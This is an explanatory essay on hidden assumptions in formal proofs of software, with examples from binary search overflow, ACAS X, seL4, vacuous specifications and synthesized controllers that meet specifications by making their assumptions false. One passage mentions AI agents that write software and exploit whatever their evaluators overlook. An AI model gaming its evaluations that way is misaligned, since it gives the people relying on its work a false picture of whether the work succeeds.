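# Hidden assumptions in formal models and proofs of software and agents

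## What a proof about a system says, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that software or hardware, or a design for it, behaves as it should. Unlike testing, which checks a program on a limited number of inputs, a proof covers all of them, including those nobody would have thought to try. Engineers use formal verification mostly where a fault would be costly or dangerous, such as in compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic code, aircraft collision avoidance and the storage systems of cloud companies.

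Proving something about a system requires a formal model, which is a mathematical description precise enough to support proofs, and a specification, which states exactly what the system must do. The next steps are to prove that the model meets the specification and to have a program check the proof, because proofs about software tend to be long and tedious, and human readers skip steps.

There are several ways to produce such a proof. In model checking, as Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe it in their Turing lecture *Model Checking*, an algorithm determines whether an abstract model satisfies a specification in temporal logic (a logic of what happens always, eventually or next). If the model doesn't, the algorithm produces a run that violates the specification. In interactive proof, a person builds the argument inside a program called a proof assistant, whose small core, the kernel, checks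 every step. An automatic solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. A verification tool gives the solver the negation of the desired property, and if the solver rules out all values, the property is proved.

All of these are used in industry. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that Amazon's engineers used model checking when redesigning the consistency protocol of the S3 storage service, and the proof assistant HOL Light to prove optimised encryption code correct. For Cedar, a language for writing access permissions, the engineers used Dafny, a programming language whose verifier relies on automatic solvers.

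Whichever route the engineers take, their proof is about the model. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, compares this to the calculations of other engineers, which hold for the real object if the builders follow the design, the model of the surroundings is faithful, and the calculation has no mistakes. A proof checker ensures only the last of these conditions.

### From the model to the world

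Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of assumptions in software that controls physical machines, write the step from model to world as a single implication:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the formal model, and x is anything the designers prepared beforehand that the proof relies on, such as training data or calibration logs. Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, the property proved of the model. On the right, w is a real system, e is the set of conditions it operates under, and G is the operational guarantee, which is the same property claimed of the real system in use. An observation could refute G but not Ĝ.

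The assumptions, A, are the conditions that must hold in reality for the property of the model to carry over to the system. Li and colleagues define an assumption over u, which combines all four items (w, e, m, x), because an assumption often compares the two sides. Their example is the assumption of no distribution shift, meaning that the data a machine meets on the road follow the same statistical pattern as its training data. Checking this requires looking at both the model and the road.

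If the model has the property and the assumptions hold, then the real system has the property. The proof shows only that the model has the property. Whether the assumptions hold depends on facts about machines, weather and people, which someone has to check.

The proof shows that G holds if the assumptions do, so when an assumption fails, G may still be true, but the proof no longer supports it. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula doesn't require this, and in practice an assumption may be unnecessary. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay in the programming newsletter Computer Things, points out that people often add assumptions just to make a proof easier. For example, a programmer might prove a text-formatting function correct only for plain English characters, although it works for every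 alphabet. A false assumption is therefore a reason to look for a fault, though there may not be one.

### A correct proof and a broken search

Binary search is the standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, low and high, that mark the stretch in which the item can still lie. It looks at the middle of that stretch, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. The line that finds the middle is

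`mid = (low + high) / 2`

with any fraction dropped. The proof that this works rests on a small fact. As long as low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high, so half of it lies between low and high. Hence the program always looks at a position inside the stretch. It then moves low to mid + 1 or high to mid − 1, so the stretch gets shorter on every pass, and the search must end, either at the item or with nothing left to search.

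There is nothing wrong with this argument. Jon Bentley proved such a program correct, and tested it, in the 1986 textbook *Programming Pearls*. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), Joshua Bloch reported that the program contained a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

The fault is in the addition. Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which run from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, that is, up to 2,147,483,647. A sum beyond the top of the range reappears at the bottom: the machine in effect subtracts 2³², or 4,294,967,296. A bug report that OpenJDK (2004), the project behind the Java library, has on file gives a real case. The user made a list of 1,100,000,000 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the very last place, and searched for the 1. Since the item lies at the far end, high stays at 1,099,999,999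 while low climbs towards it:

| Pass | low | low + high | mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

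On the sixth pass, the middle position should be 1,082,812,499, but the program tries to read the entry at position −1,064,671,149. Java stops it with an error message containing that number.

In the terms of the transfer relation, the model m is a search over the mathematical integers, which have no largest member. The abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is true, is that the search finds the item if it is there and never looks outside the list. The hidden assumption, a condition the proof depends on but nobody had stated, is that low + high never exceeds 2³¹ − 1. This always holds for lists of up to 2³⁰ entries (1,073,741,824). For longer lists, it depends on where the item is. If the user had searched for an item at the front of the same list, high would have shrunk instead of low growing, and the answer would have been right.

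Bentley wrote his proof for human readers, and whether a machine would have detected the fault depends entirely on the model it uses. Blanc and Kuncak (2015), in *Sound Reasoning about Integral Data Types with a Reusable SMT Solver Interface*, describe Leon, a verifier for the language Scala that used to translate Scala's 32-bit integers into mathematical ones. With that translation, Leon reports no fault in the midpoint line. After Blanc and Kuncak changed it to treat the integers as 32 bits wide, it found a counterexample in under half a second. The documentation of SBV, a Haskell library that relies on the same kind of solver, has a similar demonstration, in which the solver finds the counterexample low = 2,147,475,456 and high = 2,147,483,646, where the line yields −4,097.

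The choice can also be a setting in a tool. According to the manual page *Overflow Checking*, Gobra, a verifier for Go programs, checks whether sums overflow only if the user turns that check on, and then assumes 64-bit integers by default. With the check on, Gobra flags the binary search. A user who leaves it off gets a machine-checked proof that still contains Bentley's assumption.

Testing was unlikely to catch the fault either. Buchholz, who wrote OpenJDK's regression test for it, notes in the file that a proper test takes too much memory. He suggests a command that sets aside 25 gigabytes, for use on "a really big machine".

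Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the bug, because it gives the same number without computing the large sum. Bloch also offered a fix for C and C++, but it relied on another unstated assumption about arithmetic. It still added the two numbers as signed integers, and the C standard leaves the result of such an addition undefined when it is too large. Bloch corrected this version in 2008 after a reader pointed out the problem.

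### Where assumptions sit

Unbounded integers are an assumption in the model itself. A more common assumption of this kind is that the running program behaves as the model does. Amazon's engineers check a model of a design, but the system runs on separate code written in Rust or Java. That code can diverge from the model, which is why PObserve, a tool Brooker and Desai describe, checks the running system's logs against the model.

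A system's environment is everything outside it, including inputs, physics and other machines. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, studied ACAS X, a system that the US aviation authority was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They gave a machine-checked proof that from certain positions and speeds, a given piece of advice prevents a near-collision. They assumed that the other aircraft flies straight on and keeps its vertical speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, called this assumption rigid and replaced it with a weaker one, which lets the other pilot manoeuvre within a fixed limit on vertical acceleration. They could not drop this limit too, because no manoeuvre is sure to work against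 an aircraft strictly more agile than one's own.

The same proofs also make an assumption about human operators. Following the design of ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues assume that the pilot begins to comply within five seconds of an ordinary advisory, or three seconds of a strengthened one, and then accelerates at no less than a quarter or a third of gravity respectively. The theorem does not cover a pilot who hesitates for eight seconds or disbelieves the advice. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) cut a proof about one of the ACAS X models from more than 200 proof commands to 16, but better proof technique does not remove the assumption about pilots.

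*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes the hardware assumption that the contents of a memory cell change only when a program writes to that cell. This assumption is so natural that few would think to write it down. The Rowhammer attack makes it false by rapidly accessing rows of memory to disturb a neighbouring row.

Anyone who relies on a specification assumes that it captures what people want. Computer Things gives the toy example of a function that should add one to a number but subtracts one. The function still meets its specification if the only requirement is that it take an integer and return an integer. A more realistic example is "leftpad", a small routine that pads a text with extra characters to a given width. Several programmers have published proofs that their versions are correct, where "correct" means that the result has the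 right length as measured by the programming language. Users, however, want text that lines up on the screen. If a Hebrew letter carries several vowel and accent marks, the language may count each mark as a character, and the routine then adds too little padding.

Finally, a proof depends on the tools used to write and check it. Most proof assistants have a command that accepts a statement without proof, so that a person can outline first and fill in details later. If one of these commands is left in, part of the finished proof is missing. The checker itself may also be faulty, though according to Computer Things this is far rarer than every other way for verified code to fail. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and tools that must work correctly for a proof to apply but that nobody has proved correct. Identifying what is in it can take some effort. CompCert, a C compiler,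 comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does, provided the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) found no earlier detailed technical account of what that proof relies on, so they wrote one, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*.

These locations help in searching for faults, but one fault can belong to two of them. Computer Things classifies the binary search fault as a wrong specification, but says it could equally be called a broken assumption.

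### Stated, unstated and expired

Every textbook that presents binary search states that the list must be sorted, so a programmer who reads this assumption knows what to check. Makers of verified systems sometimes publish lists of such assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the operating-system kernel seL4, lists among other things the correctness of some 340 lines of assembly code. Jeannin and colleagues likewise state their assumptions about the pilot and the straight-flying intruder, and add that such restrictions weaken the guarantee. Bentley's result depended on the limit on low + high as much as on the sorting, but no reader could check the limit because it was never stated. It arose because an "integer" in the proof could be any size, while the machine's integers have a maximum value.

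An assumption can be true when a proof is written and false later, whether or not anyone has stated it. Bloch remarks that lists of a billion entries were "inconceivable" in the 1980s and common at Google by 2006. For programs with 32-bit integers, the unstated limit on list length was therefore safe when Bentley wrote and unsafe twenty years later, though neither the program nor the proof had changed. On a machine with 16-bit integers, the same line would fail on lists of more than 16,384 entries, so even in 1986 its safety depended on the computer. Computer Things lists several stated assumptions that can stop being true after the code is in service, such as how an outside supplier's software behaves, and concludes that verification cannot be done just once.

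An expired assumption is easy to confuse with one that was false from the start. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a two-line C program that checks whether a position lies inside an array before reading it. Someone could once have modelled the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and proved that the program affects only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. Since the Spectre attack was published in January 2018, it has been common knowledge that many processors continue before the check finishes and load other data too, and they were already doing so before then. A periodic review could have caught the growing lists, because anyone can look up how long lists have become, but to find the error in the cache model, a reviewer in 2017 would first have had to suspect the processor.

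## Arguments about how far a proof can reach into the world

People have argued since the 1970s about how much a proof can establish about a program in use. Some objected that nobody reads such proofs, and others that a proof concerns only a model. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction cannot settle how any physical machine will behave. These objections vary widely in strength, and some of the replies have held up better than others.

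### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program proofs cannot do for software what proofs do for mathematics. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own terms, generalised the result and used it elsewhere. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. They wrote that program proofs are long and shallow, so nobody will ever read them and they cannot go through a comparable process.

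Two of their other objections bear more directly on hidden assumptions. The first is that what people want from a program is informal, so formalizing it takes an informal step that no proof covers. The second is that a programmer who sees a verifier print "VERIFIED" for a program still "does not know within what limits it will work". They feared that designers would then remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already written that they made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to come with a proof.

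Later that year the same journal printed a batch of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The most detailed came from W. D. Maurer, who believed in verification. He replied that every correctness proof starts from an entry assertion, which states what must be true when the program begins and contains all the program's limits. He conceded that a proof about a program in a high-level language may leave out the size of the machine's integers, but said that such a proof is incomplete until someone adds a second proof about the compiled program on its actual machine. Seven years later, Bentley's textbook presented a binary search without that second proof, although Maurer had already described this sort of assumption in print.

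Maurer also pointed out that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce. Later events have supported him. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but CompCert and seL4 are counterexamples. The kernel of a proof assistant checks the steps that no reader would. A person still has to read the theorem, which can be hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

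Another correspondent, Richard Hill, sided with the critics on practical grounds. In his ten years with statistical software, the expensive errors were in specifications, where neither tests nor proofs can detect them because the program matches its specification. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent of maintenance time and enhancements for users took 40 percent. The figures are weaker evidence than he supposed, because an enhancement may meet a new request from users rather than correct a mistake in the original specification.

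Leslie Lamport, who had written one of the letters in favour of proofs, later complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted a sensible engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he admitted there had been "quite a few such proponents".

### Correct relative to a model

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States because its radar signals were reflecting off the moon. Officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to expect that a proof of the warning system's software would have helped, because the designers' model of the sky did not include the moon, and they would have based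 the specification on the same model as the program.

Smith argues that a computer works from a model, which has to leave most things out to be usable, but acts in the whole world, including the parts left out. A proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in the model's terms, so the comparison does not examine the relation between the model and the world. Smith therefore wanted to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

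He also showed how a proof can succeed when the specification is wrong. Suppose a factoring program is specified to take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always answers A = 1 and B = C meets this specification, and a proof will confirm that it does. If the programmer then rules out 1 as an answer, the program may respond to 14 with −1 and −14.

Smith still saw value in attempting proofs. He says the attempt forces designers to spell out their model, and that they often find bugs while doing so. Simulation has the same limit as proof, because it also tests the program against the model. A simulated sky without a moon would not have set off the alarm either. Smith put more trust in a long record of use where failures could be tolerated. He was writing at the time of the Star Wars missile-defence plan, and he hoped that system would never have such a record.

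### Programs as physical causes

Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, wrote that pure deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal all the consequences of executing it. Fetzer (1988) denied this in *Program Verification*. He argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and people learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that no proof can guarantee a program's performance.

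Ten computer scientists protested in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart et al., 1989), a letter to the journal. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he was attacking a straw man and that researchers in the field made no claim to an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that his target was Hoare's position, which was a straw man only if Hoare was one. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

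The better replies did not argue for certainty. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise (1989) reviewed the dispute for mathematicians and summarised a response by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith). They held that the gap between a physical logic gate and the corresponding function in logic is small enough to ignore, and that anyone who denies all connection between the two denies that physics is possible. Barwise treated verification as ordinary applied mathematics. On his view, people can learn about the world from a theorem about a model to the extent that the model fits, and they learn whether it fits partly from understanding what they built and partly from seeing the model's predictions come true. He called mistaking a model for the thing modelled the Fallacy of Identification, and thought Fetzer's opponents were more prone to it than Fetzer was.

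Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can prove anything about a real program. Any real program meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. This does refute the claim, but the dispute was about what the machine will do, and a specification that every program meets gives no information about that.

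Fetzer was right about certainty, and his critics mostly replied that they had never claimed it. But his argument applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, and it doesn't help an engineer work out which proofs will mislead. Smith's argument is more useful because it directs attention to what the model leaves out. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took much the same position as Smith. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

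Murray and van Oorschot restate the sound part of Fetzer's position without the quarrel over the word "program". Deductive statements, such as the abstract guarantee, concern abstractions and follow by logic from axioms, while inductive statements, such as the operational guarantee, concern the world and rest on observation. A proof can therefore be one good reason among others for believing that a system is secure, and an attack on the real system can show how to improve the model for the next proof.

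### What the world has to contribute

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who studied how engineers write requirements, found a place in the argument for facts about the world. They kept apart the requirement, which describes what people want to happen in the world, and the specification, which describes what the machine must do where it meets the world. What connects them is domain knowledge: statements about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. An engineer has to show that domain knowledge K and specification S together entail requirement R:

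K ∧ S ⇒ R

Smith describes an incident that fits this scheme. He saw a tractor get into trouble at automatic traffic lights because the light for the crossing road turned green when the tractor was only halfway across. Suppose the junction is 20 metres wide and the vehicles have no length.

- **R:** when one road gets a green light, no vehicle from the other road is still in the junction.
- **K:** no vehicle enters on red, and every vehicle in the junction moves at 5 metres per second or faster.
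- **S:** after one road's light turns red, the other road's light stays red for at least 4 seconds.

The last vehicle enters by the time its light turns red. At 5 metres per second it needs at most 4 seconds to cross, and the other road's light stays red for at least 4 seconds after the first light turns red. So K and S entail R, and a programmer can prove that the controller meets S.

Now a tractor enters at 2.5 metres per second just as its light turns red. Four seconds later it has covered 10 metres, and the crossing traffic gets a green light. The controller has met its specification, and both proofs are still valid. The engineers cannot find the fault by testing the controller against S, because the false statement is K, which is about the vehicles. They could lengthen the delay to 8 seconds, or make K true by banning slow vehicles from the road.

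Smith also mentions bicycles, which often contain too little metal to trigger the detector under the road. The false domain knowledge in this case is that every waiting vehicle triggers the detector. The controller can respond promptly to every signal from the detector and still leave a cyclist waiting at a red light.

### What remains when an assumption fails

The implication K ∧ S ⇒ R gives no information about a vehicle slower than 5 metres per second. When the lights change, a vehicle at 4.9 metres per second would be 40 centimetres short of the far side and the tractor is 10 metres short, but the theorem does not distinguish between them. Murray and van Oorschot call proofs brittle because when even one assumption deviates from reality, it is difficult to judge what the proof still guarantees.

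Murray and van Oorschot take one of their examples from seL4. Its proof that information cannot leak between separate partitions assumes that device interrupts are switched off, so programs have to check each device repeatedly for new events. With interrupts on, the theorem as it stands does not cover even someone who wants only to keep memory separate and does not mind a leak through interrupts. The existing proof may contain a weaker theorem that does, but nobody had extracted it at the time of writing, and Murray and van Oorschot could not say how much work that would take or whether the theorem was even true.

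Barwise's defence of applied mathematics is weakest when applied to programs. He wrote that if the axioms are close to the truth and the world is continuous enough, the conclusions will also be close to the truth. De Millo and colleagues had already denied that programs are continuous, because changing a single bit can break one, while a large change may have no visible effect. Barwise's argument holds for the junction example, where a slightly slow vehicle falls slightly short, but not for the binary search, which can fail outright because of one entry too many.

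A theorem can be less brittle if its author keeps the doubtful quantity as a variable. For the junction, one can prove that a vehicle moving at v metres per second (with v below 5) may still have up to 20 − 4v metres to go when the lights change. This covers the tractor and everything else on the road, but the author has to doubt the assumed speed before making it a variable.

A proof may also keep some of its value when an assumption fails. Bentley's search, for example, still works on all but enormous lists. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that a large proof loses all its value when one of its many assumptions turns out to be false, and they think it naive to expect every assumption to hold in practice. But they know of no way to measure how much value remains, and they ask whether anyone can even begin to.

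### Two gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) puts the older arguments into a common form, in response to AI agents that write software and exploit whatever its evaluators overlook. In its framework, two gaps lie outside any proof. The requirement gap is the difference between the stated requirements and what the people responsible for the system want. The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the world in which the system runs. A weak test suite can accept a program that breaks the stated requirements even within the model. A sound proof rules this out but leaves both gaps unchanged.

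Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, one would have to show that the requirements permit exactly the behaviours that the responsible people would accept. But people know more than they can state, they change their minds when they see a system at work, and nobody can put every possible case to them. A formal substitute for their judgement would have to handle unfamiliar cases as they would, and nobody knows how to build one.

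The argument about the model gap is close to Smith's, but it also rules out two ways around the problem. Reasoning inside a model cannot establish what the model omits. Engineers could instead test the program in the world, but many conditions are too rare, costly or dangerous to test, and others do not exist yet. Or they could write a formal description of the world and prove the program correct for everything it allows, but that description is another model, so the same question arises about what it omits.

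They grant exceptions where people have fixed both the intention and the relevant world. If people want an 8-bit adder only to return (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, under fixed rules of logic, then the 65,536 pairs are all there is to know. Both gaps are closed for that property, but not for the adder's speed or power consumption.

This is a convincing argument against certificates, but it concerns what evidence can support and is not a theorem. It also doesn't establish how large the gaps are in any particular system. A model may include everything that matters even if nobody can certify this. The standard for requirements is also stricter than safety needs. A specification that forbids some acceptable behaviour may be inconvenient, but it does no harm as long as everything it permits is acceptable. Engineers can likewise add a margin of safety by including more possibilities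 in the model than ever occur in the world, as Cleaveland and colleagues did when they allowed the other aircraft any manoeuvre within a limit. Finally, the argument gives no reason to prefer testing to proof, since Krentsel and colleagues apply it to every evaluation done before a system is in use.

### Concentrated doubt

People who make the best case for proofs accept nearly all of this. Gerwin Klein, one of the people who verified seL4, told an audience of systems programmers in 2009 that the proof was neither an absolute guarantee nor a silver bullet. In a passage quoted by Murray and van Oorschot, he says that it takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Anyone who wants to attack or defend the proved properties has to look at the assumptions. Herley and van Oorschot made the same point in 2017, arguing that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt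 on the assumptions.

A proof greatly narrows what a reviewer has to doubt. Instead of suspecting every line of the program in combination with every other, the reviewer can put the same hours into a few questions, such as whether the compiler translates the program correctly or the hardware behaves as its manual describes. Many of these questions recur from system to system, so an answer can serve more than one proof. Testing also relies on assumptions, and they are usually less likely to be true than those behind a proof. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for memory errors. To conclude from fuzzing that the program has no such errors, one must assume that in use it will never reach a state it did not reach during fuzzing, which is almost certainly false for any non-trivial program.

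However, readers can direct their doubt only at assumptions that someone has stated. A reader who applied this advice to Bentley's proof would have checked that the list was sorted, found that it was, and trusted the program more. Maurer's entry assertion has the same weakness, since it contains only the limits that its writer thought of.

A team may miss a gap in its hardware model even after warning about that kind of gap. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, a team finished the seL4 proof about information leaks. They warned that the proof would not rule out a leak through a part of the hardware that the kernel never reads. For example, someone might move the kernel to a new processor with extra registers and forget to clear them. Within a month of that warning, Murray and van Oorschot report, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the same processor for which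 the team had verified the kernel. The processor keeps a small record for a pair of instructions that coordinate access to memory. The kernel did not clear this record when switching from one partition to another, so one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The hardware model did not include the record, so the team could complete the proof without accounting for it.

Checking a hardware model for assumptions of this sort can take as much reading as the proof was supposed to save. Khakpour and colleagues proved that programs on an ARM processor cannot interfere with one another, using a model in which every result that ARM's manual leaves "UNKNOWN" has one fixed value. On a real processor, the value can change from moment to moment. Murray and van Oorschot think this difference is harmless for the property proved, but a reader would have to study about 7,000 lines of definitions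 to notice it. That is nearly as long as the C code that Klein excluded from what needs checking, although the two figures come from different projects. One careful reading could benefit many people, because other proofs about the same processor can use the same definitions, but Murray and van Oorschot add that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to do it.

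## How a valid proof can conceal an assumption

A hidden assumption in 7,000 lines of processor definitions is hard to find because there is so much to read. But a reader can also miss an assumption in a proof of a few lines, even after reading all of it and checking that every step is valid.

### Premises that contradict each other

Suppose engineers want to prove that a delivery robot stops before it reaches a wall. The true distance to the wall is d, and the sensor's reading is r, both in metres. The data sheet gives a maximum error of 0.1, so the engineers take |r − d| ≤ 0.1 as a premise. A colleague has added as another premise a measurement from a trial, in which the sensor read 5.0 at a true distance of 5.3. Together these premises imply 0.3 ≤ 0.1.

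Call this statement Q. It follows from the premises, so "Q or the robot stops in time" follows too, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But arithmetic shows that Q is false, so the other part, that the robot stops in time, must be true. The argument doesn't involve the brakes, and the same steps would also prove that the robot hits the wall.

When assumptions contradict each other, no values can satisfy them all, so an automatic solver finds no counterexample and reports that the property is proved.

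Two contradictory premises are easy to notice side by side, but in a large specification they may be far apart, and no algorithm can detect every contradiction. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) present two absurd specifications in B, a method for developing programs from specifications by proof. One has a variable that equals both 0 and 1, and the other has a function on the natural numbers whose values decrease forever. Both include the assertion 0 = 1, and most B tools would report them as "100% proven". The tools don't require proof that suitable values exist until somebody writes the program and has to supply them. That is reasonable if the program will be formally developed. But at some levels the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security products, require only a formal specification of the security policy, so nobody may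 ever check that such values exist.

Trying to formalize a familiar fact can also produce a contradiction. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and it should be impossible to find two texts that give the same string. Jaeger and Hardin point out that such pairs must exist, because there are infinitely many texts and only finitely many strings. An engineer who formalizes the requirement in the obvious way, as a premise that no two texts give the same string, can therefore prove anything about the login system that uses the function. Other contradictions involve premises that the user never wrote. In the B method, every abstract set is finite and has at least one member. A developer who forgets this and assumes otherwise gets no warning, and the automatic prover uses the contradiction to complete the remaining proofs.

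### Conditions that nothing meets

Suppose a device shares a printer between several computers and must eventually grant every request. In temporal logic, this requirement is G(r → F g), meaning that at every step, if there is a request (r), a grant (g) eventually follows. If the environment model mistakenly has the simulated computers never send a request, then r is false at every step, so the implication is true at every step. The property therefore holds for any device, including one that never grants anything.

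A proof about how a system handles requests is valid but vacuous if its premises imply that no request is ever made. These premises don't contradict each other, since a world without requests is possible, so an engineer who tests them by trying to prove 0 = 1 will fail and may be reassured. The engineer could also prove from them that every request is refused forever, though few people would think to try.

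A theorem can hold only because nothing meets its conditions, and the cause is often a combination of statements that look harmless separately. Jaeger and Hardin recall a well-known example from the standard book on the B method, a database of people where each new entry's father and mother must already be in it. The database starts out empty, so nobody can ever be added, and any claim about what happens after an addition is true. They also define lists of red and blue numbers in the proof assistant Coq, each made by adding a coloured number to an existing list. The definition leaves out the empty list, so no such lists exist, and every theorem about all of them holds.

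Certora's *Checking Specifications*, from the documentation of its tool for verifying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), describes a rule that passes vacuously, meaning without checking anything, because of the contract it tests. The rule includes a balance query that the contract always rejects, so no run gets past that line and the rule cannot fail. The documentation adds that in real projects vacuity often comes from several requirements combined.

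Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment model. This is one group's summary of its experience with first runs, which engineers go on to correct, so it doesn't show how many finished proofs are vacuous. But it does show that specialists make this mistake routinely and need a separate check to notice it.

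### Controllers that make their assumptions false

A controller can also prevent a condition from being true while it runs. In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs the controller from two formulas: Ass, which describes what the engineers assume about the environment, and Gua, which describes what the controller must guarantee. The tool looks for a controller that makes this implication true whatever the environment does:

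Ass → Gua

The implication is false only when Ass is true and Gua is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making Ass false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. They give a small specification with the same flaw, where r is a request and g a grant:

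(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

Here X means "at the next step", and ¬r W g means that there is no request until a grant arrives, if one ever does. The engineers assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. The controller must grant each request at the next step.

If a controller never grants anything, the first request goes unanswered. Ass is then false whether or not a second request follows, because a second request would repeat a request before a grant, and without one the requests would not keep coming. The controller therefore counts as correct even though it is useless.

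Many tools use a class of specifications called GR(1), for which synthesis is comparatively fast, and interpret the implication more strictly. The controller must satisfy its safety guarantees (those a run can violate at a definite moment) for as long as the environment satisfies its safety assumptions. This rules out the controller above, because the missing grant comes before the environment violates any assumption. But if the engineers require a grant only "eventually", there is no definite moment at which the guarantee is violated, so a controller that never grants anything is acceptable again.

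*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a strategy, produced by the synthesis tool slugs, that meets its specification by making an assumption false. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners of a maze with three columns and two rows, where the only way between the rows is through the middle column. A second robot, which counts as part of the environment, gets in the way, and the engineers assume that it keeps visiting the other two corners. A sensible strategy is to wait until the second robot has cleared the passage and then go through. In the strategy that slugs produced, the first robot waits for the second to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. The second robot can never return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to visit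 anything.

Majumdar and colleagues tried five sizes of maze, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy for all of them. When they made blocking impossible by letting the second robot jump over the first, the same algorithm produced proper strategies.

Majumdar and colleagues add the requirement that, at every point in every run, the environment must still be able to fulfil the assumptions about what keeps happening. An algorithm that enforces this found the sensible strategy, but the strategy was larger, with 46 states instead of 10 in the smallest maze and 14,259 instead of 397 in the widest. They point out that the added requirement also contains an assumption. It ensures only that some route remains open for the other robot, and assumes that the robot is flexible enough to use it. If that robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it goes on to the upper right,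 the new strategy can still block it.

Another approach is to restrict which assumptions are allowed. One proposal that Bloem and colleagues review accepts an assumption only if the environment can fulfil it whatever the controller does. They consider this condition rather strong. In the maze, it would reject the assumption about the second robot. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) describes how to compute assumptions that are strong enough for the controller to succeed, that the environment can implement, and that exclude no run in which the specification holds.

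These repairs do little when an assumption fails for reasons other than the controller's actions. Once Ass has failed, any behavior by the controller satisfies the implication. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system specified for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 aircraft arrived at once, the system could stop serving all of them and still meet its specification. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a similar problem on a small scale. The engineers assumed that after the forklift turned, its distance sensor would report a clear path. They inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong with it. When they ran it, the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. They considered a weaker assumption, that turning eventually leads to a clear path, but it was still too strong. They also saw the forklift turn once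 when something blocked it, and then wait for the obstacle to go away.

None of the eleven approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared produced controllers that were correct, kept trying when an assumption failed or success was uncertain, and also helped the environment fulfil its assumptions.

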